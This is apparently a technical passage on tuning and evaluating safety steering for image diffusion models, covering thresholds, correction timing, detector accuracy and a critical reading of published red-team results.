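| A gradient and time to regenerate unsafe images | Prompt-noise optimisation | Under 20 seconds for most difficult prompts instead of 2.5 |

An operator with a tight time limit should try a fixed negative prompt first, since it needs no outside model and adds only one prediction per step. If it spoils too many harmless pictures, dynamic prompting is the next method to try. Safe Denoiser adds little enough computation to be combined with either, but because of the Chihuahua test, the operator should check its effect on unrelated subjects before using it.

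## Setting strength, threshold and timing, and recognising when they are wrong

The operator has to choose the threshold, the step size and the range of steps in which corrections may happen. Published values are useful starting points, but they depend on the outside model, the score and the generator, so anyone who changes one of these has to tune again.

### A tuning procedure

1. Collect unsafe prompts, everyday harmless prompts, and harmless prompts close to the forbidden subject, such as swimwear or surgery. Give each prompt several fixed seeds, the numbers that determine the random noise.
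2. Generate all the images without corrections, but score the clean estimate at every step.
3. Set the threshold so that most unsafe images cross it and few harmless ones do.
4. Turn corrections on with a small step size. For each image, log the harm score at every step, the number of corrections, and the length of each correction relative to the clean estimate.
5. Keep the threshold fixed and double the step size until unsafe content stops decreasing or images start to look damaged.
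6. Keep both values fixed and shorten the range of steps, starting from the end.
7. Check the settings on prompts that played no part in the tuning.

The threshold should be based on each image's highest score across all steps, because one high score is enough to trigger a correction. With 50 steps per image, a threshold that only 1% of scores from harmless images exceed could still trigger corrections in up to half of those images.

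Fixed seeds also help test the program. If an image that received no corrections differs from the unsteered image with the same seed, the program has an error or draws its random numbers in a different order.

### Why 0.23 and 75 do not carry over

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues use a threshold of 0.23 and a step size of 75, which they chose by looking at sample images. In their examples, a lower threshold triggers more corrections and leaves fewer unsafe images. A larger step size also makes images safer but can damage them.

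Everyday images score about 0.32 on average against their own full captions, compared with the threshold of 0.23. It is more useful to compare the threshold with the scores that harmless images get for the forbidden phrase, which an operator has to measure. Another CLIP model can give higher or lower scores across the board, so an operator who changes models should reset the threshold so that the same share of test images crosses it, rather than keep 0.23.

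The right threshold also depends on the list of phrases, since a longer list gives an image more chances to cross it. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues used the same two settings for all three of their lists. They measured the aesthetic score, a model's prediction of how people would rate an image, on harmless COCO captions. The average fell from 5.076 by 0.007 with the single phrase "violence and nudity", by 0.075 with the four-term list, and by 0.128 with the concepts from Stable Diffusion's filter.

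The step size depends on the score's formula. The safe-for-work sampler divides the gradient of the cosine by the cosine, so at the threshold of 0.23, a step size of 75 multiplies that gradient by about 326 (75 / 0.23). Tan and colleagues set their strength to only 10, but their log-odds divide each cosine by a temperature. With a temperature of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.9, their update multiplies the difference between the gradients for the best forbidden and best harmless phrases by about 900. The two samplers also apply their corrections at different points, so even these multipliers are not directly comparable. The relative length of the correction, taken from the log, is a better basis for comparing set-ups.

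### When to correct

Early corrections can change a picture most, because its layout is not yet fixed, but they can also alter parts that the user wanted. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues warn that strong guidance at an early step may shift the image away from its prompt's meaning. Late corrections mostly preserve the layout, but by then the forbidden content has formed and few steps remain to repair any damage.

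Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, argue that corrections should be strong early and then stop. Their method, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, pushes the clean estimate away from unsafe reference images, as Safe Denoiser does. The push comes from the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Here one distribution is the single clean estimate $x$ and the other is the set of $N$ reference images $y_i$. The similarity of two images is

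$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The squared discrepancy is then

$$E(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i} k(x,y_i)$$

Only the last term depends on $x$. The sampler adds $\lambda\nabla E$ to the clean estimate, where $\lambda$ is the strength. This moves the estimate away from a weighted average of the references, in which the nearest ones have the most weight.

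The code in the paper's appendix recalculates the width at each step from the distances to the nearest references. If all the distances double, the width doubles too, the similarities stay the same, and the push only halves. Harmless images therefore also receive a push, which stops only when the time window ends. With a fixed width, the push would vanish for an image far from every reference.

#### The argument for an early window

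Kim, Kim and Park support the early window with a *control barrier function*, a tool from control theory. This function, $h$, is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. *AegisFlow* (2026) explains that the idea is to keep $h$ from falling whenever it reaches zero, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

Let $u$ measure progress from pure noise at 0 to a deadline $s_c$, and let $\beta(u)$ be the strength of the correction. The argument makes two assumptions about images near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Each unit of correction raises $h$ at a rate of at least $\mu$, and the generator itself changes $h$ at a rate of at most $L(u)\,|h|$. The theorem then rests on the bound

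$$h(s_c) \;\ge\; e^{\int_0^{s_c} L}\,h(0) + \mu\int_0^{s_c} e^{\int_u^{s_c} L}\,\beta(u)\,du$$

The exponential inside the last integral is largest when $u$ is small, so early corrections contribute most. If $L$ is 1 throughout a window of length 1, a correction at the start contributes about 2.7 times as much as the same correction at the end.

The researchers present this as a theoretical guarantee on their conference poster, but the proof has a gap. The second assumption limits how fast the generator can change $h$, but not in which direction. The bound is correct while the image is unsafe. Once $h$ is positive, the generator may pull it back towards zero, and the effect of an early push then decays. In the same example, a push at the start would have only 0.37 times the effect of one at the end. This matters in practice because a prompt for forbidden content keeps pulling the image back.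 The theorem therefore does not show that earlier corrections are always better.

Kim, Kim and Park acknowledge a different limitation, that the correction may not point in the ideal direction near the boundary. They also call the assumption about the generator strong, but defend it by saying that an image reaches the unsafe region near the end of denoising, when the generator changes little. However, they use the theorem to justify corrections at the beginning of denoising.

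#### The timing test

The experimental evidence is better. Kim, Kim and Park added their method to *SAFREE* and varied the time window on three red-team prompt sets for nudity. They used three schedules:

- **Equal strength:** the window always began at the start of denoising and covered between 20% and 95% of it.
- **Equal total:** the windows were the same, but longer ones used weaker corrections so that the total stayed constant.
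- **Shifted window:** a window of about 20% moved from the start of denoising to the end.

In all three, the attack success rate was lowest when corrections covered only the first 20% or 40% of denoising. The shifted window gives the clearest evidence about timing because strength and length stay nearly constant.

At equal strength, more attacks succeeded with the longer window, which is surprising because a longer window includes all the corrections of a shorter one. The corrections may have been too strong, since this test used a $\lambda$ of 0.03, twenty times the 0.0015 in the paper's main comparison. The result may not hold for weaker corrections.

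Stopping early also preserves image quality. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 until it reproduced its training images, then used those images as references to avoid. The 95th-percentile similarity to the training images fell from 0.437 to 0.317 with corrections at every step and to 0.328 with an early stop, which achieved about nine tenths of the reduction. The early stop also gave a better FID, 32.44, compared with 43.07 for corrections throughout and 41.19 for the unsteered model.

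Published settings may not reproduce published results, even on the same generator. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) tested *SAFREE* with Safety-Guided Flow on MMA-Diffusion, one of the three prompt sets, and found an attack success rate of 58.1%, where Kim, Kim and Park had reported 42.3%. Both groups measured about 60% for *SAFREE* alone, so most of the reported gain disappeared in the second test, for reasons that are unclear.

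#### Choosing a window

Other methods apply corrections at different times. Park and colleagues correct the generator's predictions during the first 30% of denoising. Moving the correction to the middle 30% raised the attack success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, but this comparison used only three samples of 30 prompts, and variation between samples could explain an even larger difference. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) keeps its corrections at full strength for the first 72% of denoising and then fades them.

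*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) applies corrections throughout sampling instead of stopping early. It makes the smallest corrections needed to keep the image inside a region that narrows towards the safe set, and it proves that the final sample lies in that set. If an operator defined the safe set by a CLIP score, the proof would guarantee only that the final image had an acceptable score, and the image could still contain the forbidden subject.

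A sampler with a threshold needs a short correction window less than Safety-Guided Flow does, because it does not correct an image once the score is low. A reasonable starting point is to allow corrections at every step, then turn them off for the last steps and check whether more unsafe images appear. If the early scores do not separate safe from unsafe prompts, the operator should also turn off corrections for the first steps. The program should still score the finished image, so that the operator can withhold it if the forbidden subject appeared after corrections stopped.

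### Separating the decisions

Many safety methods use one description of the forbidden subject to decide what to avoid, whether it is present, how to change the image and when to stop. *Decoupled Safety Control* separates these decisions. It is an addition to *SAFREE* or SLD, and its evidence comes from the generator's own predictions instead of an outside model. A sampler guided by an outside model could separate the same decisions.

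At each step, the program compares the unsafe direction with the wanted direction, which is the one the harmless part of the prompt supports. It can then suppress the unsafe direction, make a more careful correction, or leave the step to the original method. The more careful correction leaves out some or all of the component along the wanted direction. Suppose a correction has a component of 3 along the wanted direction and one of 4 at right angles to it. If the unsafe and wanted directions overlap strongly, the program removes the 3 and keeps the 4.

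With *SAFREE*, the addition reduced the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 60.1% to 16.7%. On harmless captions, FID improved from 25.29 to 20.95, while the CLIP score fell slightly, from 30.98 to 30.36. Five PhD students who didn't know which method had made each MMA-Diffusion image marked 13.1% as unsafe for *SAFREE* with the addition, compared with 47.9% for *SAFREE* with Safety-Guided Flow. The addition took only 0.16 seconds more per image.

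To test each decision, the researchers replaced it with *SAFREE*'s usual behaviour and left the other four in place.

| Decision replaced | Attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Which evidence to use from the current step | 39.4% |
| How to weigh unsafe against wanted content | 41.9% |
| Whether to suppress, correct carefully or leave alone | 45.2% |
| How to construct the correction | 46.2% |
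| How strongly and how long to apply it | 49.2% |

Replacing any one of the five decisions removes at least half of the improvement. The five losses add up to far more than the total gain, so the decisions depend on one another, and the table does not show what each would achieve alone. The last row changes both strength and timing, so its large effect cannot be attributed to timing alone.

The researchers chose the settings on separate calibration prompts and used them unchanged on all the test sets for each of the two original methods. This makes it less likely that the gains come from fitting the settings to the tests.

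### Harmless prompts that change

When steering alters harmless images, the log contains corrections for prompts that should have none. Comparing the steered and unsteered images for the same seed shows what changed, such as clothing added to a statue or blows removed from a boxing match. If everyday prompts are affected, the threshold is too low. If only subjects close to the forbidden one are affected, raising the threshold enough to spare them may also let unsafe images through.

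To find out why these nearby subjects cause trouble, Park and colleagues collected 30 phrases for each of seven unsafe categories and converted them into vectors with a text encoder. They then measured the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions over which the vectors spread. It was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. The lists contain only 210 phrases, so almost every phrase added its own direction, and no small set of directions represents everything unsafe.

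They also trained a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a single flat boundary, to distinguish unsafe phrases from general harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of unsafe phrases it had not seen, but flagged 27.0% of harmless phrases on related subjects, such as combat sports and medical emergencies, compared with 3.4% of general harmless phrases. Removing more unsafe directions from the vectors increased the distortion of harmless phrases on related subjects.

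This analysis applies most directly to prompt-editing methods like *SAFREE*, but a CLIP score for one forbidden phrase has a similar weakness. It also measures closeness to a single direction, so an image of surgery can score high for "violence" without being violent.

Park and colleagues' method, CALM, replaces the single direction with matched pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases. For each pair, it subtracts the prompt's similarity to the harmless phrase from its similarity to the unsafe one. It combines these differences within each category and corrects for at most three categories with a positive result. If no category has a positive result, it leaves the prompt unchanged. In an ablation, the attack success rate was 45.6% after removing one general set of unsafe directions and 6.7% with the complete method.

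An operator could use the same idea to score images. Suppose a picture of a marble statue has a similarity of 0.26 to "nudity" and 0.28 to "a classical marble statue". A threshold of 0.23 on the first score would trigger a correction, but the same threshold on the difference between the scores, −0.02, would not. Park and colleagues tested the pairs on prompts, not on clean estimates, so the operator would need to check that using the difference does not let unsafe images through. For example, a picture of a naked person beside a statue might also match the harmless phrase better.

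### Forbidden content that survives

Carvajal Reyes reports that the safe-for-work sampler struggles when nudity is central to the image and works much better when the image contains other things as well. This is probably because the sampler can remove one element and keep the rest of the scene, but when nudity fills the image, the generator has little else to build on.

If the sampler corrected the image at nearly every step and the score stayed high, the prompt is probably restoring the content after each correction. The operator can start the corrections earlier, increase the step size, or weaken the prompt's influence by reducing classifier-free guidance while the score is high. If none of this works, the operator has to add a negative prompt, edit the prompt's embedding, or withhold the image.

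If forbidden content is visible but the log shows few or no corrections, a larger step size will not help much. Either the threshold is too high or the outside model does not recognise the subject. Lowering the threshold solves the first problem, and the second requires different phrases or another outside model.

### Damaged images

Corrections that are too strong can leave fine repeated texture, patches of unnatural colour or distorted bodies. In the log, the corrections are large relative to the clean estimate, and the score may jump up and down between steps. The first remedy is to halve the step size. If the damage is mainly in fine detail, the operator should also stop the corrections earlier.

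A cap can prevent occasional very large corrections without weakening the others. Park and colleagues cap each correction to the generator's prediction at the length of the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, so the correction is never larger than the prompt's influence before classifier-free guidance strengthens both. For the safe-for-work sampler, a similar cap could limit the change to a fixed percentage of the clean estimate's length.

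Aesthetic scores can exaggerate how much steering damages images from unsafe prompts. With the four-term list, the safe-for-work sampler lowered the average score from 5.342 to 4.552 on prompts written to produce unsafe images. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suspect that the aesthetic model rates explicit images more highly, so part of the drop would come from removing the explicit content. Comparing images made from the same seed with and without steering is a better way to judge damage.

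### A score that falls while the content stays

In the most misleading failure, the logged harm score falls below the threshold and corrections stop, but a person can still see the forbidden subject because the gradient has only added patterns that lower the score. Researchers call such a gradient *adversarial* because attackers use the same weakness to fool image classifiers.

*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* argued in 2024 that only additional training can fully resolve this problem. Training the classifier on noisy images is not enough. The paper also found that classifiers trained to resist adversarial patterns give clearer gradients, which suggests using such a model for steering where one exists.

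Gradients can still be adversarial when the classifier scores the clean estimate. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) finds that scoring the clean estimate gives high accuracy even with a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. But a classifier that labels an image correctly can still label it differently when a faint pattern is added.

The best way to detect this failure is to score the finished images with a second model that isn't used for steering, and to look at a sample of them. If the steering score falls much further than the second score, the sampler is probably exploiting a weakness in the outside model, and a larger step size would make this worse. It is better to steer with two different outside models at once, since a pattern that wrongly lowers one model's score is less likely to lower both. Averaging the gradient over several slightly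 shifted or cropped copies of the clean estimate may also help, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves.

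## Testing a steered generator: what to measure and what the main experiments found

A sound test runs the generator with and without steering on the same prompts and seeds, then compares how often unsafe images appear and how much harmless images change. In the main experiments, the safe-for-work sampler cut detected nudity to about a third but reduced other harms much less. Tan and colleagues' energy steering did well against red-team prompts, but they tested it only on nudity and famous people.

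### Choosing the prompts

A test should include ordinary prompts that often lead to unsafe images. The usual source is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a collection of about 4,700 prompts from Lexica, a website where people share generated images. The prompts cover seven categories of harm, and many contain no explicit words.

Red-team prompts test the safety measure against users who try to defeat it. Tan and colleagues generate one image per prompt from four sets designed to elicit nudity: P4D (147 prompts), Ring-A-Bell (79), UnlearnDiff (142) and MMA-Diffusion (1,000).

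A low attack success rate means little unless it is compared with the unsteered generator's rate. *InGuard* (2026), a study from Alibaba, ran several prompt sets on five recent generators without safety measures and had a vision-language model judge the images. The table gives the share of pornographic prompts that produced a risky image. RevGen is the study's own prompt set.

| Prompt set | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image-2512 | HunyuanImage-2.1 | FLUX.2-klein | InternVL-U |
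|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.0% | 44.8% | 60.3% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.2% | 2.7% | 25.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| I2P | 16.5% | 4.3% | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| RevGen | 64.1% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 30.5% | 47.1% |

More than 95% of MMA-Diffusion prompts succeed on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but only 1.2% succeed on FLUX.2-klein. A safety method that lowered the success rate to 1% on FLUX.2-klein would therefore have achieved almost nothing.

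Tests on harmless prompts measure how much steering damages images that were already acceptable. Most papers use COCO captions, which rarely come close to a forbidden subject. RevGen also contains harmless prompts written to resemble forbidden ones. For example, its policy forbids the cartoon character Doraemon but allows "a round blue robot animal without ears". A steering method that reacts to surface resemblance would spoil such images, and a test with COCO captions would probably miss the problem.

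### What a detector's figures mean

With thousands of images, researchers rely on automatic detectors, whose errors affect the result. If a share $\pi$ of the images is truly unsafe, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the measured rate is

$$s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A measured fall from 15.9% to 5.3% would then mean a true fall from 15.8% to 3.7%, a reduction of 77% instead of 67%. However, if steering damages a body enough to confuse the detector but not a human viewer, $s$ falls and the method looks safer than it is.

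**The cut-off.** NudeNet gives each body part it finds a confidence score, and the researcher decides what score counts as a detection. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues use 0.2, the software's default. Tan and colleagues use 0.45 for UnlearnDiff and 0.6 for the other three sets. If steering lowers an image's score from 0.7 to 0.5, the image changes from unsafe to safe at a cut-off of 0.6 but remains unsafe at 0.45 or 0.2. The two papers' NudeNet rates are therefore not comparable. Publishing the raw scores, or the rates at several cut-offs, would solve this.

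Q16, the usual detector for harms other than nudity, works on CLIP embeddings. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues point out that it uses a different CLIP model from their sampler, but two CLIP models can have the same weaknesses. An adversarial correction, which fools the sampler's CLIP model without making the image safer, could therefore lower Q16's score too. A detector with a different design and different training data provides stronger evidence that the images are safer.

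**Missing harms.** NudeNet detects only body parts, so it misses a massacre if everyone in the image is clothed. Q16 has nearly the opposite weakness. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how many risky images different detectors recognised in 14 categories of harm. Besides Q16, they tested a pornography detector from LAION and Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. They asked Qwen2.5-VL about each image twice, first with a general definition of the category and then with a description of the specific risky elements.

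| Harm | Q16 | LAION detector | Qwen2.5-VL, general definition | Qwen2.5-VL, specific description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 10.5% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Weapons and conflict | 79.2% | 2.6% | 77.2% | 96.2% |
| Blood | 88.5% | 2.2% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Illegal trade | 21.4% | 22.7% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Copyrighted cartoon characters | 10.3% | 0.5% | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| Average of all 14 categories | 47.9% | 17.1% | 71.0% | 91.8% |

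A low Q16 rate on sexual prompts is weak evidence of safety, since Q16 recognised only about one in ten explicit images. The specific descriptions work much better on average, but each covers only the harm it describes. If a prompt about theft produces an image with no theft but a lot of blood, the model should answer "no", and the image counts as safe. The figures also cover only risky images, so they do not show how often each detector flags a safe one.

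### Measuring quality and using human judges

To calculate FID, an image-recognition network extracts features from each set of images. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value depends on the reference set. Tan and colleagues compare steered images with real COCO photographs, which measures realism. Zhang and colleagues compare them with the unmodified generator's images, which measures change.

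The number of images matters just as much. Tan and colleagues report an FID of 20.73 for 30,000 COCO captions and 74.91 for 1,000, using the same CLIP model for steering in both tests. The score is higher in the smaller test because it had too few images to estimate the covariances well, not because the images were worse.

FID is also computed over a whole set of images, so faults in a few barely change it. When a threshold determines which images are corrected, an FID close to the unsteered value may only mean that few were. To find out what corrections do to harmless images, a tester should examine the corrected ones separately.

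A drop in CLIP score is bad for a harmless caption but desirable for a prompt for violence or nudity, because an image that matches such a prompt is unsafe.

Human judges should check at least a sample of the images, without knowing which method produced each one. The sample should include images that the detector passed, since any unsafe images it missed will be among them. If the judges find nothing unsafe in 300 randomly chosen images that passed, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the images that passed are unsafe. Neither of the two main papers reports ratings by human judges.

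Judging these images can be distressing, so Zhang and colleagues used adult volunteers, showed them examples of what they might see, let them stop at any time, and gave them a ten-minute break after every half hour. To reduce the effect of cultural differences on the labels, they also recruited volunteers from different countries and gave them written definitions.

### The safe-for-work sampler on Stable Diffusion

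Carvajal Reyes and colleagues tested their sampler on I2P prompts in the sexual content, violence and harassment categories. They generated ten images per prompt, in five batches of two, and compared their three lists of forbidden concepts: the single phrase, the concepts from Stable Diffusion's filter, and the four terms. They also tested ESD, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet detected each body part, and then the share that Q16 marked as inappropriate.

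| Detected | Unmodified | ESD | One phrase | Filter's concepts | Four terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female breast | 11.10% | 2.00% | 5.40% | 4.44% | 3.27% |
| Buttocks | 4.85% | 1.22% | 2.45% | 1.61% | 1.31% |
| Female genitalia | 2.26% | 0.25% | 1.02% | 0.82% | 0.54% |
| Male genitalia | 1.29% | 0.64% | 0.94% | 0.79% | 0.72% |
| Anus | 0.042% | 0.058% | 0.033% | 0.029% | 0.017% |
| **Any of these** | **15.93%** | **3.98%** | **8.52%** | **6.64%** | **5.26%** |
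| **Inappropriate (Q16)** | **30.8%** | **26.3%** | **26.6%** | **35.9%** | **27.9%** |

With the four terms, the sampler removed about two thirds of the detected nudity. On the prompts tagged as sexual, the share of images containing nudity fell from 24.74% to 10.26%. Detections of female genitalia fell by 76%, but those of male genitalia fell by only 44%. ESD shows a similar difference.

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues write that 5.26% is the lowest rate of all the models they tested, but their own table gives 3.98% for ESD. The same claim appears in the slides for Carvajal Reyes's thesis, where it is correct because the table there omits ESD. The researchers probably left the sentence in when they added ESD to the comparison.

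The Q16 results are much weaker. With the single phrase, detected nudity fell by 46%, but the share of images Q16 marked fell by only 14%. Q16 misses most pornography, so its figures mainly reflect violence and other disturbing content. Naming violence in the forbidden phrase therefore seems to have had only a modest effect on violent images.

The filter's concepts would rank second among the three lists on NudeNet results alone, even though the Q16 rate rose. That rise also shows that Q16 results do not simply follow the steering score, although Q16 and the score both use CLIP.

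#### Effects on the images

The next table shows how each method changed the images' aesthetic scores and their CLIP agreement with the prompts. Besides I2P, the researchers used 500 COCO captions and 30 "template" prompts designed to produce unsafe images.

| Prompts and measure | Unmodified | ESD | One phrase | Filter's concepts | Four terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, agreement | 0.320 | −0.008 | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
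| I2P, agreement | 0.314 | −0.020 | −0.028 | −0.028 | −0.021 |
| Template, agreement | 0.338 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| COCO, aesthetic | 5.076 | −0.135 | −0.007 | −0.128 | −0.075 |
| I2P, aesthetic | 5.093 | −0.020 | −0.340 | −0.391 | −0.402 |
| Template, aesthetic | 5.342 | −0.073 | −0.362 | −0.628 | −0.790 |

ESD ran in different software and started from different noise, so its changes are relative to a separate set of unmodified images.

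The sampler changed both measures less than ESD did on harmless captions, but much more on the template prompts. With the four terms, agreement with the unsafe prompts fell by 0.070, compared with 0.015 for ESD. This is a good result for safety, but it is not independent evidence. The sampler lowers the CLIP similarity between its images and words such as "nudity", so the images should also score lower against prompts that describe nudity.

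The aesthetic predictor is also based on CLIP. NudeNet is the only measure in this experiment that does not depend on CLIP, so the nudity result is the most trustworthy.

### How certain the percentages are

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues say they generated about 16,000 images per method, but their results imply about 23,900. The thesis slides list 2,391 prompts, and ten images for each would make 23,910. In the table's rarest category, the unrounded percentages for the unmodified generator and the three versions of the sampler correspond to 10, 8, 7 and 4 images out of 23,920.

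If all the images were independent, the 95% margin of error for a rate $p$ from $n$ images would be

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 5.26% and 23,920 images, this is ±0.28 percentage points. But ten images from the same prompt are not independent. A prompt that produces one nude image will probably produce others, so the tenth image adds less information than an image from a new prompt. With $m$ images per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the margin grows by a factor of

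$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

The paper does not report the correlation. If it were 0.3, the margin would be ±0.54 points. If all ten images from a prompt had the same result, the correlation would be 1 and the margin would be ±0.89 points, the same as with one image per prompt.

ESD's rate of 3.98% is 1.28 points lower than the sampler's 5.26%. The margin for that difference is ±0.38 points if the images are independent and ±1.19 in the extreme case, so ESD's lower rate is unlikely to be chance. On Q16, ESD and the one-phrase sampler differ by 0.33 points, with a margin of about ±0.8 even if the images are independent, so the experiment does not show which is better.

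A tester who can generate 1,000 images gets more precise results from one image for each of 1,000 prompts than from ten for each of 100. But generating several images per prompt is useful for finding prompts that defeat the method only some of the time.

### Energy steering against red-team prompts

Tan and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the four red-team sets. The table gives attack success rates measured with NudeNet, along with FID and CLIP score (multiplied by 100) on 30,000 COCO captions. CURE, like ESD, changes the generator's weights. The last column shows which results the researchers copied from other papers because they could not obtain complete code.

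| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID | CLIP score | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93.4% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 20.50 | 31.48 | No |
| *SAFREE* | 40.4% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 25.4% | 23.51 | 31.09 | No |
| CURE | 10.7% | 1.3% | 16.9% | 28.1% | – | 31.18 | Yes |
| Safe Denoiser | – | 12.7% | 46.9% | 20.7% | 22.55 | 30.66 | Yes |
| Safety-Guided Flow | – | 5.1% | 29.7% | 16.4% | 23.73 | 30.36 | Yes |
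| Energy steering with CLIP | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 20.73 | 31.48 | No |
| Energy steering with a vision-language model | 11.2% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 21.11 | 31.18 | No |

The vision-language version has the lowest rate on MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiff and ties with CURE on Ring-A-Bell. The CLIP version has the lowest rate on P4D, but its lead over CURE and the vision-language version is less than one percentage point. The CLIP version does worse than SAFREE, CURE and Safety-Guided Flow on Ring-A-Bell, and worse than both methods that use reference images on UnlearnDiff.

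These differences are less certain on the smaller prompt sets. On Ring-A-Bell, the CLIP version let through 8 of 79 attacks (95% interval about 5% to 19%), and the vision-language version let through 1 (about 0% to 7%). On MMA-Diffusion, which has 1,000 prompts, the margins of error are only about two percentage points either way, so the vision-language version's lead over CLIP there is probably real.

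#### Problems with the copied results

The copied rows come from tests with different baselines. In the paper on Safe Denoiser, Kim and colleagues measured 80.9% for unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 on UnlearnDiff, whereas Tan and colleagues measured 67.6%. For *SAFREE* on Ring-A-Bell, Kim and colleagues found 27.8% and Tan and colleagues found 8.8%. Safe Denoiser might have scored considerably better than the table suggests if it had been run in Tan and colleagues' set-up.

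The Safe Denoiser row is also misleadingly labeled, because its figures are identical to those Kim and colleagues reported for *SAFREE* and Safe Denoiser together. For Safety-Guided Flow, the 29.7% on MMA-Diffusion is well below both conflicting rates for its combination with *SAFREE*, 42.3% and 58.1%. The copied figure may belong to a different configuration.

The strongest comparison in the table is between energy steering, *SAFREE* and the unmodified generator, because Tan and colleagues ran all of them. Energy steering beats *SAFREE* on all four sets with the vision-language model and on three with CLIP. Both versions also have a better FID than *SAFREE*.

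#### Two sets of figures for the same model

The paper's appendix compares outside models of different sizes. The comparison includes both models from the main test, but the results for CLIP are much lower.

| Outside model and test | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, main test | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP, appendix | 6.8% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
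| Vision-language model, main test | 11.2% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Vision-language model, appendix | 11.6% | 1.3% | 10.9% | 3.5% | 6.8% |

Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference. According to the appendix, the test uses the same set-up, but the two P4D results cannot both come from one image for each of 147 prompts. The appendix rates correspond to whole numbers of images (10 and 17), but 10.5% and 11.2% do not. A different version of the prompt set may partly explain the difference, but it would not explain the gaps on the other sets.

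The vision-language model is clearly better than CLIP in the main test, but CLIP is slightly better on average in the appendix. The main table alone is therefore not enough reason for an operator to choose the slower vision-language model.

### Suppressing famous people

Tan and colleagues also tested whether steering can stop Stable Diffusion v1.4 from depicting a particular person. They chose ten celebrities, wrote ten prompt templates for images such as studio portraits and press photographs, and generated one image for each combination. A smaller CLIP model estimated whether each image showed the named person.

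They repeated this with each celebrity in turn as the forbidden one. Both the CLIP and the vision-language versions greatly reduced the smaller model's confidence that images showed the forbidden person, while its confidence for the other nine stayed high. The pattern also held for the CLIP version when they suppressed two, four or nine people at once.

The researchers extended the test to 20 celebrities and suppressed up to 18 at once. They report that the method remained selective. However, the 18-person test is difficult to interpret because dark cells on the diagonal of the heatmaps indicate successful suppression according to the main text, while bright diagonals indicate correct results according to the appendix.

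The test has the same weakness as Q16 because the steering and checking models are both CLIP models from OpenAI. A change that stops one from recognising a face may also stop the other, even if a person would still recognise it. A face-recognition system and a few human judges would test this better, especially for an operator who has to prevent fake images of real people.

### Tests that cover more harms

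Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt to cover harms that the nudity sets leave out. It contains 6,432 prompts in six main groups: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. People checked the category labels and removed prompts whose images did not show the intended harm. Across eight generators, the prompts for the first four groups produced risky images 74% of the time, compared with 32% for I2P. Part of this gap arises because the researchers selected prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two of the eight generators.

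For the benchmark's main measure, the tester generates two images per prompt and counts the prompt as successful if either is risky. This differs from an attack success rate. If each image independently has a probability $p$ of being risky, the measured rate is $1-(1-p)^2$, so a generator that produces risky images half the time would score 75%.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine safety methods on the benchmark, including *SAFREE* and negative prompts, but none that steers with the gradient of an outside model. Methods without additional training did worse than fine-tuned generators when they had to suppress several kinds of harm at once. This is a reason to test outside steering on several harms together, but it does not show how well it would perform, since an outside model may recognise harms that the generator's own text encoder represents poorly.

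Results by category can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. *DiSCO* (2026), which presents a defence that optimises prompts, also reports results for several older methods on I2P. With ESD, Q16 flagged 15.3% of images from sexual prompts, 32.1% from self-harm prompts and 39.0% from violent prompts. With *SAFREE*, the rates were 14.0%, 31.1% and 34.9%. Q16's failure to recognise pornography may explain part of the difference between sexual and violent prompts, so these figures need checking with a second detector too.

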